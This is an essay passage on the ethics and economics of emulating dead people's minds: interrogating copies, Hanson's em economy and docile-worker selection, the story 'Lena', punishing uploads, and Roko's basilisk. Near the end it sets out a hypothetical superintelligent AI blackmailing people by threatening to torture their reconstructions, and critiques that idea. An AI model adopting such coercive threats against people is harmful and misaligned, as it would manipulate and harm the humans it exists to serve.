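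He also has to recognise the truth when he hears it. He can test the code to a safe, and he can try as many passwords as he likes on an encrypted file he has, though a bank would lock the account after a few wrong guesses. An accomplice's name is much harder to check. If 1% of sessions produce the right name and 20% a plausible lie, 500 sessions will yield about five correct answers and 100 false ones. The right name might stand out if the lies vary, but a cover story the person rehearsed while alive could come up far more often.

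Finally, the emulation must have the memory. If the scan missed it, no session can recover it, and an emulation under pressure might invent something to make the questions stop.

Hiding a secret from oneself would not help much. Schneier, in *Subconscious Keys*, quotes a proposal by cryptographers to teach people a password through a specially designed computer game, so that they can log in without consciously knowing it. An interrogator can't force a prisoner to reveal a password he doesn't consciously know, but someone with a faithful emulation of him could have it take the login test.

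If the emulation can feel, each failed session is a real interrogation, and resetting it erases the memory but does not undo the suffering. Resetting also leaves the copy unable to testify about earlier sessions, so if it later got the chance to complain, it would remember only one session out of 500.

Some people would defend questioning a copy in an emergency, such as when a kidnapper has died and his victim is still alive somewhere. Their case is stronger because the questioning can be repeated, which makes it more likely to work than questioning a living suspect. But the victim would probably die before technicians could turn the kidnapper's brain into an emulation. The method is better suited to secrets that stay useful for years, such as the names of informants or the keys to a fortune.

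### Who controls the computer

An interrogator needs the emulation's file and a computer to run it on. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions people's fear that their minds could end up on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have their interests at heart. It notes that this fear may be stronger in people who believe the emulation would really be them.

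*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that the dangers of the technology depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily take it. The paper is about catastrophe on that scale, but computer security also matters to a single emulated person, because a thief with a stolen file and stolen processing time could run 500 sessions at almost no cost.

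Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to arrive early, while processors are slow, because its effects would then come gradually. Slow processors would also limit interrogators. They judged that publishing the software makes emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favored publishing. Outsiders could then check an emulation's host program for backdoors, but a thief would also have the software needed to run a stolen file.

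Better security keeps out thieves, but it doesn't protect an emulation from a host company that turns hostile, because the company needs the decryption key to run it. Ordinary encryption protects a stored emulation only until someone runs it.

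## An economy of copied minds with the dead as workers

A company that hosts an emulation could profit by putting it to work, even without extracting any secrets from it. The economist Robin Hanson has described in detail what might follow if employers could copy a skilled mind as easily as a file. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as synapses and cells, before anyone understands how they produce intelligence. The engineers could then move a mind onto a computer without knowing why it works, much as programmers move old software to a new machine. Hanson (2016) expanded the idea into *The Age of Em*, a book about a world dominated by brain emulations, or "ems".

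Hanson mostly has living volunteers in mind. But in a footnote to the 1994 essay, he suggests that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads were frozen after death in the hope of revival. This could happen if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains than those of living people.

### How copying drives down the wage

In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who is already an upload. The copy would have her skills and memories but not her possessions, her husband or her job, so it would have to support itself. She doesn't care whether there are more of her, only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If it can earn enough as a lawyer, she agrees. She might agree even if the copy started out in debt for its own hardware. She keeps accepting offers until pay has fallen to the lowest income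 on which she thinks a copy could have a worthwhile life. Other lawyers can't protect their wages by refusing to copy themselves, because a few capable lawyers who accept can fill the market.

Somebody has to pay for a copy's hardware, however low a wage the copy will accept. If the hardware costs 2 dollars an hour, running one copy day and night for a year costs 2 × 24 × 365 = 17,520 dollars. If a year of the lawyer's work sells for 60,000 dollars, each copy brings in 42,480 dollars more than it costs, so anyone who can get hold of a copy and a computer has a reason to start another. The extra copies compete for the same clients, and the price falls. Investors keep adding copies until a year of work sells for about 17,500 dollars.

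Running the copies faster changes little. Hanson estimates that an emulation's running cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a copy running ten times faster does ten times the work for about ten times the money. Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copies also compete for computers, and can bid up the price of hardware while their wages fall. If the rent in the example rose to 3 dollars an hour, the wage would settle at 26,280 dollars a year, and the copies would be no better off.

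*The Age of Em* makes a looser prediction than the arithmetic. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the running cost once emulations of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and engineers know about 1,000 useful ways to tweak them. The lawyer's original 60,000 dollars is 3.4 times her running cost, so she could keep her whole surplus and still be within that range. The wage falls to the running cost only if competition is close to perfect.

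### Who gets the money

A living upload with legal rights could keep the 42,480 dollars, less whatever she owed her lenders. Hanson expects uploads to spend a large part of their wages repaying loans, and argues that ordinary people could grow rich by owning shares in the lenders. A dead person with no legal standing cannot own wages, negotiate a loan or sue an employer, so the surplus goes to whoever controls the file and the computer. Someone running 10,000 copies would clear about 425 million dollars in the first year. Heirs might demand a share, but they too would be living off the dead person's work.

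As competition grows, customers get part of the surplus through lower prices, and the owners of computers get part of it through higher rents. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says that capital earns all the income if cheap machine workers can replace people. The dead worker only ever gets the electricity that keeps the emulation running.

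Hanson thinks low wages at least protect emulations ("ems") from slavery. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he argues against setting a minimum wage for them. If an em costs 10 dollars a year to create and the market wage is 100, many people will be tempted to copy ems against their will and torture them into working on hidden computers. If the wage is close to the cost, a slave owner gains little. *The Age of Em* treats em slavery as possible but barely profitable.

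Hanson is probably right about the incentive, but his argument is little reassurance for the dead. The gap between wage and cost is widest at the beginning, when few people have been scanned, and by his account many of those few could be cryonics patients. Competition might close the gap in a year or two, but a fast emulation could live through centuries in that time. Small margins also add up, since 100 dollars a year from each of a million copies is 100 million dollars a year.

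In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider whether mass-produced digital minds could have stronger claims to resources than any human. If each of the 10,000 copies is a person who earned the surplus, the holder owes them 425 million dollars a year. But if the law gave every copy a fixed income, people could collect more money by making more copies. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, the next guide in the same series, suggests treating all copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income. For a dead worker, the scheme would also need a trustee other than the employer.

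### The case that the workers could be content

Hanson does not think a subsistence wage would make an emulation miserable. An emulation needs only a computer, power and cooling to subsist. It need not be hungry, sick or dirty, and it could spend its free time in beautiful simulated surroundings. In *The Age of Em*, workers have a comfortable retirement at slow speeds, which cost very little, and usually a right to suicide. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson rejects the comparison with slavery because most people who ever lived were poor but did not live like slaves.

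He also expects emulations to view death differently. In *The Age of Em*, "spurs" do most of the work. These are copies created for a short task and ended or retired by the end of the working day. The 1994 essay compares a copy's end to forgetting what happened at a party because you were too drunk, since only the experiences since the last copying are lost. Parfit's view of survival gives this some support, because a morning's work adds little to what connects a spur with its surviving copies. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that someone survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He acknowledges that this question was about being replaced by one's own successor, whereas a spur ends while copies that split off earlier carry on.

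Hanson asks critics to look at this world as its inhabitants would. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares rejecting it out of hand to disowning a child without finding out how the child lives.

Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan (2016) expects most ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that slavery has been the exception even in highly competitive societies, and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labor. He thinks ems are best compared with the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody would try to improve by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he adds that the first scans will destroy the brain, so either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or someone has to kill them against their will.

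This leaves out people who are already dead. Slicing a preserved brain does not legally count as killing, and the dead person can't negotiate terms first. Someone who paid for cryonics in 1990 may have hoped to wake up among friends or doctors, but did not agree to draft contracts. Hanson's model looks acceptable in the lawyer's case because she decides whether each copy should exist, whereas nobody asked the cryonics patient. In another footnote, Hanson suggests that cryonics patients who want to become uploads might give explicit permission. That would help those who want the work, but not patients who left no instructions.

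### Selecting workers who won't refuse

Hanson and Caplan agree that employers would be selective about whom they copy. In 1994 Hanson expected falling wages to favor capable people who value life even when it is hard, and investors to seek out candidates with the most "extreme and pliable values". In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan argues that they could go further and copy the most "robot-like" humans, workaholics with hardly any private life who serve without complaint. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says that Hanson's entire analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory settles this.

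Caplan argues that copying also makes threats more effective. An ordinary slave can hide how much work he is capable of. But an emulation's owner could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and then threaten all the others with pain if they achieve less. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as an example of skilled workers motivated by fear. Hanson replies that Soviet slave labor was not known for its productivity.

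Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, argued that fast ems would be hard to supervise. If a human owner checks on them once a day, each worker goes three or four years of its own time between inspections. An owner could hire fast ems as overseers, but would then have to trust them. *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of research on slavery, lists sabotage, theft, escape and the cost of supervision among the factors that determine whether owning people is profitable.

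These costs are a reason to choose docile workers. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan notes that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening them. (Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and so thinks this would be a great outcome for humanity.) The two economists' argument over torture matters less than it seems, because an owner who can choose among minds may never need to hurt one to get it to work.

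Shulman shows how strongly competition could favor one kind of docility, the willingness to be deleted. Suppose the lawyer works eight hours a day and sleeps or rests for the other sixteen. If the owner starts a fresh copy every morning and deletes it eight hours later, the annual hardware bill falls from 17,520 to 5,840 dollars. The copy can't retain what it learns from one day to the next, which rules out some jobs, but for the rest the owner can charge a third of the old price. At that price, a copy that refuses to be deleted each day can't earn enough to cover its hardware. Shulman thinks owners might also raise output severalfold by storing a mind at its most alert and starting every task from that saved state.

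He calls groups of copies that accept this "superorganisms", because their members sacrifice themselves for shared aims as ants do. He expects these groups to dominate an unregulated market. Their owners could test thousands of copies in staged situations to see which stay loyal, and could delete workers before experience changed their minds. They could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies at once, use the best performers as templates for the next generation, and delete the others.

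The same technique can manufacture consent. Suppose a holder wakes 100 copies of a dead man and gives each a different account of where he is and what the work is for. Ninety-nine refuse and one agrees. The holder deletes the 99 and makes 10,000 copies of the one that agreed. Every worker can then truthfully say that he agreed to be there.

The workers' contentment is no better evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, warns against guessing how emulations would feel from how we would feel in their place. Owners could adjust a worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so they would choose whichever mood was most productive. That might be "joyful eagerness", which could make the workers' lives close to paradise, or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom compares the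 bad version to running uphill on a treadmill with 49 years to go until the next break, which is also your death. He doesn't predict which it would be, and he adds in a footnote that the arrangement might be deeply wrong even if every worker were constantly pleased.

Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing an AI that matters morally to be a willing servant impairs its autonomy, and that this is a reason not to create it, though other considerations could outweigh that reason. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a reply to Bostrom and Shulman, takes the other side. It argues that if programmers create a mind that wants to do its job, that mind does not belong to an abused caste working without its consent.

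The reply is somewhat persuasive for a mind that never wanted anything else, but much less so for a copy of a dead person, who had a family and ambitions before anyone chose a job for him. To make him a willing servant, the holder must remove some of his earlier wishes or discard the copies that act on them.

### "Lena" and the management of a copied brain

Hanson explains why owners would want cooperative workers but says little about how a supervisor would handle one. The short story "Lena" (2021), by the pseudonymous writer qntm, depicts this in detail in the form of an encyclopedia article from the future. The article is about MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that anyone managed to run. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, volunteers for the scan in 2031 and survives it. He and the researchers control the file at first, but it spreads without his permission, and American courts find that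 he has no right to decide how others use it. He comes to wish that every copy could be deleted.

Most other scans in the story wake up disoriented and then panic, so users have to put them through a procedure to make them cooperate. Acevedo wakes up pleased that the experiment worked and keen to help. Users have found by trial and error that it is best to tell him the year is 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious of how good the simulation is, and a much later one makes him ask about the world he has missed. If he must know the real date, users tell him that the original Acevedo is enjoying his retirement, because he withdraws and works less willingly when he learns that the original is dead.

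The story adds deception to the model. Hanson's lawyer knows what she is agreeing to and Caplan's slaves know what they fear, but Acevedo works willingly because his users control what he believes. Lying to him is cheaper for them than paying him or hurting him. A holder would have a particular reason to lie to dead workers, who might be less productive if they learned they had died.

*The Age of Em* predicts that employers would copy the most productive people, but in "Lena" Acevedo is popular largely because he is easy to start. In the lawyer's case, two hours of persuasion before each eight-hour shift would raise the hardware bill by a quarter, so a slightly worse lawyer who needed no persuading could be better value.

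A reader in the discussion thread *Lena by qntm (2021)* pointed out a weakness in this. A sensible user would persuade a scan once, save its state and start every later copy from there. Shulman's owners would do the same, so they would make the saving only once. The reader takes this oddity as a sign that the story is a parable about slavery and labor rights, and cites qntm's follow-up post, "'Lena' isn't about uploading". On this reading, the story's target is bland language like "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours", which can describe an atrocity or, with small changes, a warehouse shift. A parable isn't evidence of what future employers would do, but "Lena" does show that an employer could coerce a worker who feels no pain and makes no complaint.

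### Whether anyone would hire the dead

Even in Hanson's world, few of the dead would be in demand. He expects most wages to go to the copies of 1,000 people, an elite comparable to today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Most people die old, and Hanson expects employers to prefer young people for later scans because he thinks minds grow inflexible with experience.

Outdated skills would matter less because the owner would have to retrain only one copy. A lawyer who died in 1995 might need two years of study at 17,520 dollars a year, but spread over 10,000 copies, that comes to about 3.50 dollars each. The dead would also appeal to owners because, unlike living volunteers, they can't bargain. An owner might choose a less able lawyer with no rights rather than an excellent one who wanted a share of the profits.

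All this assumes that employers need human minds. *The Age of Em* supposes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In a talk about the book, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities, with no acceleration. At that rate, human-level AI would be two to four centuries away.

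That forecast now looks wrong. By December 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were writing software and doing much other skilled work. These agents are not copies of people, and human brain emulation is probably still decades away. Hanson partly anticipated this in his own example. In another footnote to the 1994 essay, he suggests that the computers of the day might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if someone could write the program.

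The wage argument also applies to AI agents, which could undercut emulations of the dead. Suppose an agent can do the lawyer's job for 50 cents an hour. Competition would push the price of a year's work toward 4,380 dollars, and the emulation, which still costs 17,520 dollars a year to run, would lose its owner about 13,000 dollars a year. The real prices are unknown, but the agent has an advantage because an emulation has to run a whole brain, including parts the job doesn't need, such as those that move limbs. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era might end once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs. If that happens before uploads arrive, they may never do most of the work.

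Agents still make mistakes that a good lawyer would not, and some clients may always want human judgment. But agents have decades to improve before a human emulation could compete with them. Today's imitations already show that an employer gains little by making a capable program imitate a dead person. Kiriluk's scientific papers help his chatbot sound like him, but a laboratory that wanted research done would use the underlying language models directly.

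### Work that only a human brain or a particular person can do

Some employers would still need a human brain, though any healthy one might do. A drug company could test a treatment for depression on thousands of copies of the same patient, each starting from the same state. Hanson foresaw experiments that combine the equivalent of drugs, or even torture, with repeated runs from identical starting points. He did not advocate them but thought that someone somewhere would carry them out if they worked. An AI agent could not replace the copies, because the researchers want to know what happens to people. The dead would be convenient subjects because permission might be easier to get, which is also why cryonics patients were likely early uploads.

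Other buyers want a specific person. A widow may want her husband back, a party may want its former president's endorsement, and readers may want another novel from a writer who died halfway through a series. Much of this work doesn't require a mind, as the existing trade in imitations shows. SKF needed only Garbo's face and voice for its advertisement, and a reconstruction of her that could feel might have refused to appear in it.

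On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson discussed a television episode in which a company makes an emulation of a singer and sells it to her fans, who can chat with her and get advice on their hair and clothes. He found the product believable but the setting absurd, because an emulation cheap enough for that would be cheap enough to take over every other job too. His objection would hold in a world without capable AI, but if AI agents already do the other jobs more cheaply, companionship from a famous singer may be one of the few things an emulation can still sell.

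The singer's surplus would also last longer than the lawyer's, because any competent lawyer can undercut another, but no rival company can supply the same singer unless it steals a copy. Hanson and Shulman both note that a group of copies could limit its own numbers to keep prices up, and a sole owner could do the same. If fans pay 10 dollars for an hour that costs 2, the owner makes 8 dollars an hour for as long as the singer stays popular. A million fans who each spend an hour a day with her would earn the owner a profit of 8 million dollars a day.

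An emulated singer's main competitor would be an imitation of her, which might sound the same and cost a few cents an hour to run. The emulation's owner could charge more only if fans cared whether she felt something when she talked to them, and believed that she did.

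## Punishing a copy: thousand-year sentences and Roko's basilisk

Some holders might want only to see a reconstruction punished, not to get work or information from it. People have gone to great trouble to punish the dead even when they had only a corpse.

### What people wanted from punishing corpses

In January 897 Pope Stephen VI put the body of an earlier pope, Formosus, who had been dead for about nine months, on trial in Rome. The corpse sat on the papal throne in its vestments while Stephen accused it of perjury, of serving as a bishop while a layman, and of moving illegally from one bishopric to another. A deacon answered for Formosus. After the guilty verdict, Stephen's men stripped the body, cut off the three fingers of the right hand used for blessings, and eventually threw it into the Tiber. The procedure may have had a precedent. According to National Geographic (2016), Gregory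 the Great, a sixth-century pope, required the condemnation of people who had died in mortal sin and lay buried in churches, and cited cases of exhumed corpses.

Moore argues in *The Body of Pope Formosus* that the main purpose was to annul what Formosus had done in office. Romans had similarly smashed disgraced emperors' statues, mutilated their bodies and cancelled their decisions. Formosus had used the severed fingers to ordain priests and crown an emperor, and Stephen wanted to undo the ordinations and perhaps the coronation. Stephen also had a personal interest, because Formosus had made him a bishop. If that appointment was void, nobody could accuse Stephen of moving between bishoprics himself. The historian William Monroe adds that some Romans may have revered Formosus as a martyr, so Stephen disposed of the body to deprive them of relics and a tomb.

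Two chronicles report that blood ran from the corpse's mouth, which Moore reads as a hint that Formosus was still suffering. Whether or not Formosus suffered, Stephen needed the public to accept the verdict, and it didn't. Romans deposed Stephen within the year, and he was strangled in prison. Later synods restored Formosus's reputation and banned trials of corpses.

The English Parliament had more success with Oliver Cromwell, who ruled the country after the execution of King Charles I and died in 1658. *An Act for the Attainder of severall persons*, in Statutes of the Realm, records that after Charles's son regained the throne, Parliament declared Cromwell and three other dead men guilty of high treason, as if a court had convicted them in their lifetimes. The king took their estates, which their heirs would otherwise have kept. The same law established a yearly fast on January 30, the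 date of Charles's execution, as a "lasting Monument" of the nation's abhorrence of it.

In December 1660 the House of Commons ordered the serjeant at arms to have the four bodies dragged to the gallows at Tyburn and hanged in their coffins. On January 30, 1661, executioners hanged the bodies of Cromwell and two of the others, cut off their heads and put the heads on spikes outside Westminster Hall, according to Westminster Abbey's *Oliver Cromwell and Family*. That September a royal warrant ordered the bodies of Cromwell's mother and sister removed from the abbey, and workmen threw them into a pit.

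The body may not have been Cromwell's. He was buried quietly, and his state funeral centred on an effigy and a coffin that was probably empty. *Cromwell's Body* explains that when searchers produced three corpses, people only assumed they knew where he lay. A mistake would hardly have mattered for Parliament's purposes, because it had already taken the property and the crowd saw the new king's enemies on the gallows.

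An imitation would serve such purposes better than a corpse because it could confess. A government could televise the trial of a dead dictator's chatbot and have it beg for forgiveness, even though the chatbot felt nothing. The reconstruction would need a mind only if the punisher wanted the offender to suffer.

### A thousand years by evening

In *Enhanced punishment*, a blog post of August 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache asked whether technology could make punishment more severe without inhumane treatment. A British court had just sentenced the mother and stepfather of Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old whom they had starved, beaten and killed, to life imprisonment with a minimum of 30 years. Roache assumed that retribution was appropriate in such a case and called the sentence "almost laughably inadequate" compared with what they had done to him.

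She listed several possibilities. Doctors might extend prisoners' lives so that a life sentence lasted for centuries. Prisons might use research on the perception of time to make sentences seem longer, and robot guards would not need to keep prisoners content to protect themselves. Technicians might also upload a convict's mind and run it a million times faster. The convict would then serve a thousand years, or about 8.77 million hours, in just under nine hours. (Roache gives eight and a half, a figure she takes from Bostrom.) A few more hours would allow several centuries of rehabilitation. The convict could then return to a body, if that were possible, or live in a simulated world.

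Newspapers and other blogs took this as a proposal. *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, a reply on the same Oxford blog, referred to her "approbation" of such technology, and The New Atlantis said her rhetoric would suit a gulag warden. Roache answered in *The future of punishment* in March 2014 that she endorsed none of the methods and was examining them because nobody should adopt them without ethical scrutiny. She rejected the view that retribution is the only legitimate purpose of punishment, but was open to the idea that it matters.

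The misunderstanding is understandable, because in the original post Roache complained that a sentence was too light and then suggested ways to lengthen it. She conceded to a commenter that she should have distinguished more carefully between floating an idea and endorsing it. But the 2013 post already contained a condition that would rule out punishing many reconstructions. She wrote that before anyone used uploading as a punishment, we would have to be sure that it moved the convict into the computer rather than killing them or merely copying their brain activity. She seriously doubted that philosophers would ever settle this well enough.

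One commenter objected more generally that Britain already has the means to torture criminals, such as racks and branding irons, but doesn't use them because it holds that a state must not inflict that much suffering, whatever the criminal did. If that principle is right, it also rules out new ways of inflicting that much suffering. Roache replied that there might be room to make the most severe sentences harsher before they became inhumane. That is plausible for a somewhat stricter prison, but much less plausible for a thousand-year sentence.

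Severity is also hard to judge in advance. Roache pointed out that many American prisoners sentenced to death ask for life imprisonment instead, so they apparently regard the longer punishment as the milder one. An uploaded convict might find a simulated cell bearable for a century and intolerable for the next nine centuries. If the convict's mind ran a million times faster than normal, a guard's five-minute break would leave the convict unattended for nine and a half subjective years.

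The greatest practical problem is that nobody could correct a mistake in time, because a wrongly convicted upload would serve the full thousand years before a lawyer finished drafting the appeal. Gabriel Horcasitas waited 17 months for an Arizona court to vacate his sentence.

### Whether a copy deserves the original's sentence

Roache was writing about living offenders. If an offender is already dead, some of the usual reasons for punishment disappear. He can't commit another crime, so nobody needs to lock him up, and he needs no rehabilitation unless someone brings him back. Retribution, which Roache explains as imposing a deserved deprivation proportional to the crime, is still a reason to punish him.

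If only the person who committed a crime can deserve punishment for it, whether a copy deserves punishment depends on whether it is the same person as the original. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke tied responsibility to consciousness of the act. He thought that punishing a man for something he had never been conscious of would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. A faithful copy that remembers committing the crime would seem to pass Locke's test. But Locke also recognised that someone might remember doing something he never did, and he trusted God not to let people suffer for such errors. A person who builds reconstructions can deliberately give a newly created mind a false memory of committing murder.

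Parfit's view is less absolute. He suggested that a convict may deserve less punishment if his psychological connections to the man who committed the crime are weak, and none if they are very weak. On this view, an exact emulation of a murderer made the day after the murder could deserve severe punishment, while a rough likeness built from letters might deserve none. Courts punish people for what they do, not for having a criminal's temperament. By that standard, a punisher could not justify making a copy suffer just because it has the murderer's cruelty, if the copy has never hurt anyone.

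Copying makes proportionality harder to apply. Suppose a murderer deserves 30 years and a holder starts 1,000 faithful copies of him. If each serves the full term, the holder inflicts 30,000 years of prison for a crime that merited 30. If they split the sentence equally, each serves about 11 days, and with a million copies each would serve about 16 minutes. When five people commit a murder together, a judge doesn't divide the term by five, because each of them took part. That reasoning doesn't support a full sentence for every copy, because there was only one murderer at the time and the copies all remember being him.

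Resetting a copy helps an interrogator but creates a dilemma for a retributivist. Suppose a copy serves its 30-year sentence and the holder then restores it to its state before the sentence, so that it remembers the murder but not the prison. If it must serve the 30 years again, the holder can keep resetting it, and the sentence has no limit. If the earlier term counts, then one copy's punishment can count for another. It is then hard to see why 1,000 simultaneous copies should have to serve more than one sentence among them, or why any should have to serve one if the original served his in full before he died.

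Inaccuracy is even more damaging. Suppose the surviving records of a dead official include his signature on a deportation order but nothing about why he signed. He may have been eager, or a superior may have threatened his children. A court would want to know which, and so would the builder, who has to give the reconstruction some memory of that day. If the builder chooses eagerness, the reconstruction will remember being eager and may confess to it with real shame. The confession adds no evidence, because it only repeats the builder's guess in the official's voice. The Arizona judges objected to much the same thing in the video of Christopher Pelkey, although nobody could be imprisoned for what Pelkey's figure said about itself.

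When a court is unsure whether a living suspect is guilty, it still has to decide whether to release someone who may be dangerous. It doesn't face this problem with a dead suspect, because if nobody builds the reconstruction, no killer goes free and no innocent copy suffers. To justify building one for punishment, a retributivist would have to think it so important for the guilty to suffer that it was worth creating someone who might be innocent and making them suffer. Few defenders of ordinary prisons are committed to anything like that.

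### Roko's argument

Punishment can also be used to influence other people, which requires less certainty about who deserves what. In July 2010 a user called Roko applied this idea to future AI on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko imagined a superintelligent AI whose goal is to do what is best for humanity. It could save more people the sooner it existed, so it would prefer that people in the past had hurried to create it. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, he suggested that the AI might punish everyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to prevent them. It would particularly target people who had thought about such an AI in advance, since only they could respond to the threat of punishment.

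According to the argument, merely hearing it puts you in danger, so readers named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, though many retellings present the argument as an attempt to extract donations. When another user pointed out that threats of torture would provoke angry opposition rather than donations, Roko sided with the opponents.

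The AI could directly punish anyone still alive when it arrived, and would need to reconstruct only those who had died. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes the version with reconstructions, in which the AI threatens to clone people and torture the clones, and identifies at least four premises behind it.

**Accurate reconstruction.** The AI must be able to rebuild people who died before it existed. Nobody can do this today, and for most of the dead too little survives. The AI would also have to know who had heard of it and failed to help. Forum posts and bank records would identify some of these people, but someone who read the argument over a friend's shoulder and never mentioned it would leave no record of having read it. The premise might come true for people who preserve their brains or leave enormous archives, but it looks false for everyone else.

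**Concern for one's copy.** The threat works only if the living person cares what happens to the reconstruction. Someone who believes that no copy could be them has no selfish reason to obey, but they may still care, because most people would care about a stranger in agony. For them, the AI's threat would resemble a kidnapper's, except that the hostage doesn't exist yet. The premise therefore holds for more people than those who identify with their copies, although few would give away their entire income for a hypothetical stranger.

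Some versions of the argument suggest that you may already be a copy, living in a simulation that the AI is using to test you, so the threat doesn't depend on whether you care about a copy. But if you are in such a simulation, the AI already exists, and no donation you make there can help create it.

Roko's AI would have to influence choices made before it exists, whereas a kidnapper makes his threat before the family decides whether to pay. To explain how such a threat could work, Roko relied on theories in which two agents can coordinate without any contact.

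LessWrong explains the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays more. Causal decision theory, which ranks choices only by what they cause, therefore recommends defecting. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so you will either both get $10 or both get $1. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, partly so that players in this position could get the $10.

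The same reasoning can connect people who live at different times. Suppose Alice lives before Bob, who will be a computer program, and she knows his code exactly. The code makes Bob treat her well if she left him money and badly if she didn't. Alice can work this out before anyone switches Bob on, so she has a reason to leave the money. She learns of the threat by reading the code, so nothing has to travel back in time.

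This works for Alice because she knows everything about Bob. A LessWrong reader in 2010 had only a vague idea that some AI might punish people. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. So the premise may hold for two programs that can inspect each other, but it fails for people who only imagine an AI.

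Once the AI exists, its targets have already either helped or not, and torturing them can't change that. Suppose the AI gains 1,000 units of value from a donation and loses one by torturing someone. If the person donated, the AI has 1,000 units. If not, it has zero, and carrying out the threat would leave it with minus one. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore not carry out the threat.

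An AI that keeps commitments even when they no longer benefit it might carry out the punishment, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, it would do better if people believed the threat and it then did nothing. People would need a strong reason to rule out a bluff before fearing the threat. An AI that acted on humanity's considered values would have a further reason not to torture anyone, since those values condemn torture. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust but thought a utilitarian AI might inflict it anyway.

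A comment below LessWrong's article suggests credibility as a better motive. If the AI expected future opposition, it might punish those who had failed it in the past to show new opponents that it keeps its word. The objection that the past is fixed does not rule out this motive, because the punishment is meant to influence future opponents. But the AI would not need real victims, since convincing footage of imitations screaming would frighten opponents just as much and take fewer resources than building minds that suffer.

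Roko's argument works only if all four premises hold for the same person and the same AI. The two premises about the threat are the weakest, and they would remain weak even if reconstruction became routine.

### Yudkowsky's reaction and the ban

Roko reported that the idea had given one person at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky replied furiously, partly in capital letters, and called Roko an idiot. He wrote that thinking about a future blackmailer in enough detail was the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out its threat. He then deleted Roko's post and banned the subject for several years.

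Outsiders concluded that LessWrong's members believed the argument, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" in 2014. LessWrong's article says most commenters had rejected it immediately, and quotes a longtime user, Gwern, who thought only a few members took it very seriously. The ban made this hard to establish, because people who rejected the argument couldn't explain why on the site.

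Yudkowsky later said he had never believed that a benevolent AI would torture people who heard of it. He had worried that someone might find a variant that worked, and he saw no reason to leave the idea in public because it could not benefit anyone. This mostly fits his 2010 comment, in which he already doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger but also gave the blackmailers' possible motives as a reason for the ban. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as calling the deletion "a huge mistake". Roko came to regret writing the post, according to IFLScience.

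The ban spread the idea much further than the post would have. The only known harm from the basilisk is the distress it caused some readers, and the ban left some of them without the best reassurance, which was a clear explanation of where the argument fails.

### Rival AIs and the refusal to pay

Showing that the premises are weak doesn't reassure everyone. If each of the four premises independently had a one in 100 chance of being true, the whole argument would have a one in 100 million chance, but someone who fears a bad enough punishment may still think it safer to comply. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued similarly that people should live as if God exists, because they would lose little if he didn't and gain heaven if he did. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) discusses a finite version, Pascal's mugging, in which a threat succeeds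 because the threatened harm is astronomical. In its example, someone threatens to destroy every paperclip in the universe unless an AI that cares only about paperclips gives in. The AI does so even if it puts the chance that the threat is real at one in a trillion. The paper suggests that an AI might change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

The traditional reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some may punish people for worshipping the wrong one. Likewise, for each machine that would punish people who failed to help build it, one can imagine another that punishes those who helped, or one that rewards helpers and leaves everyone else alone. If punishment is equally likely for helping and for not helping, the two threats cancel out, however terrible the punishment.

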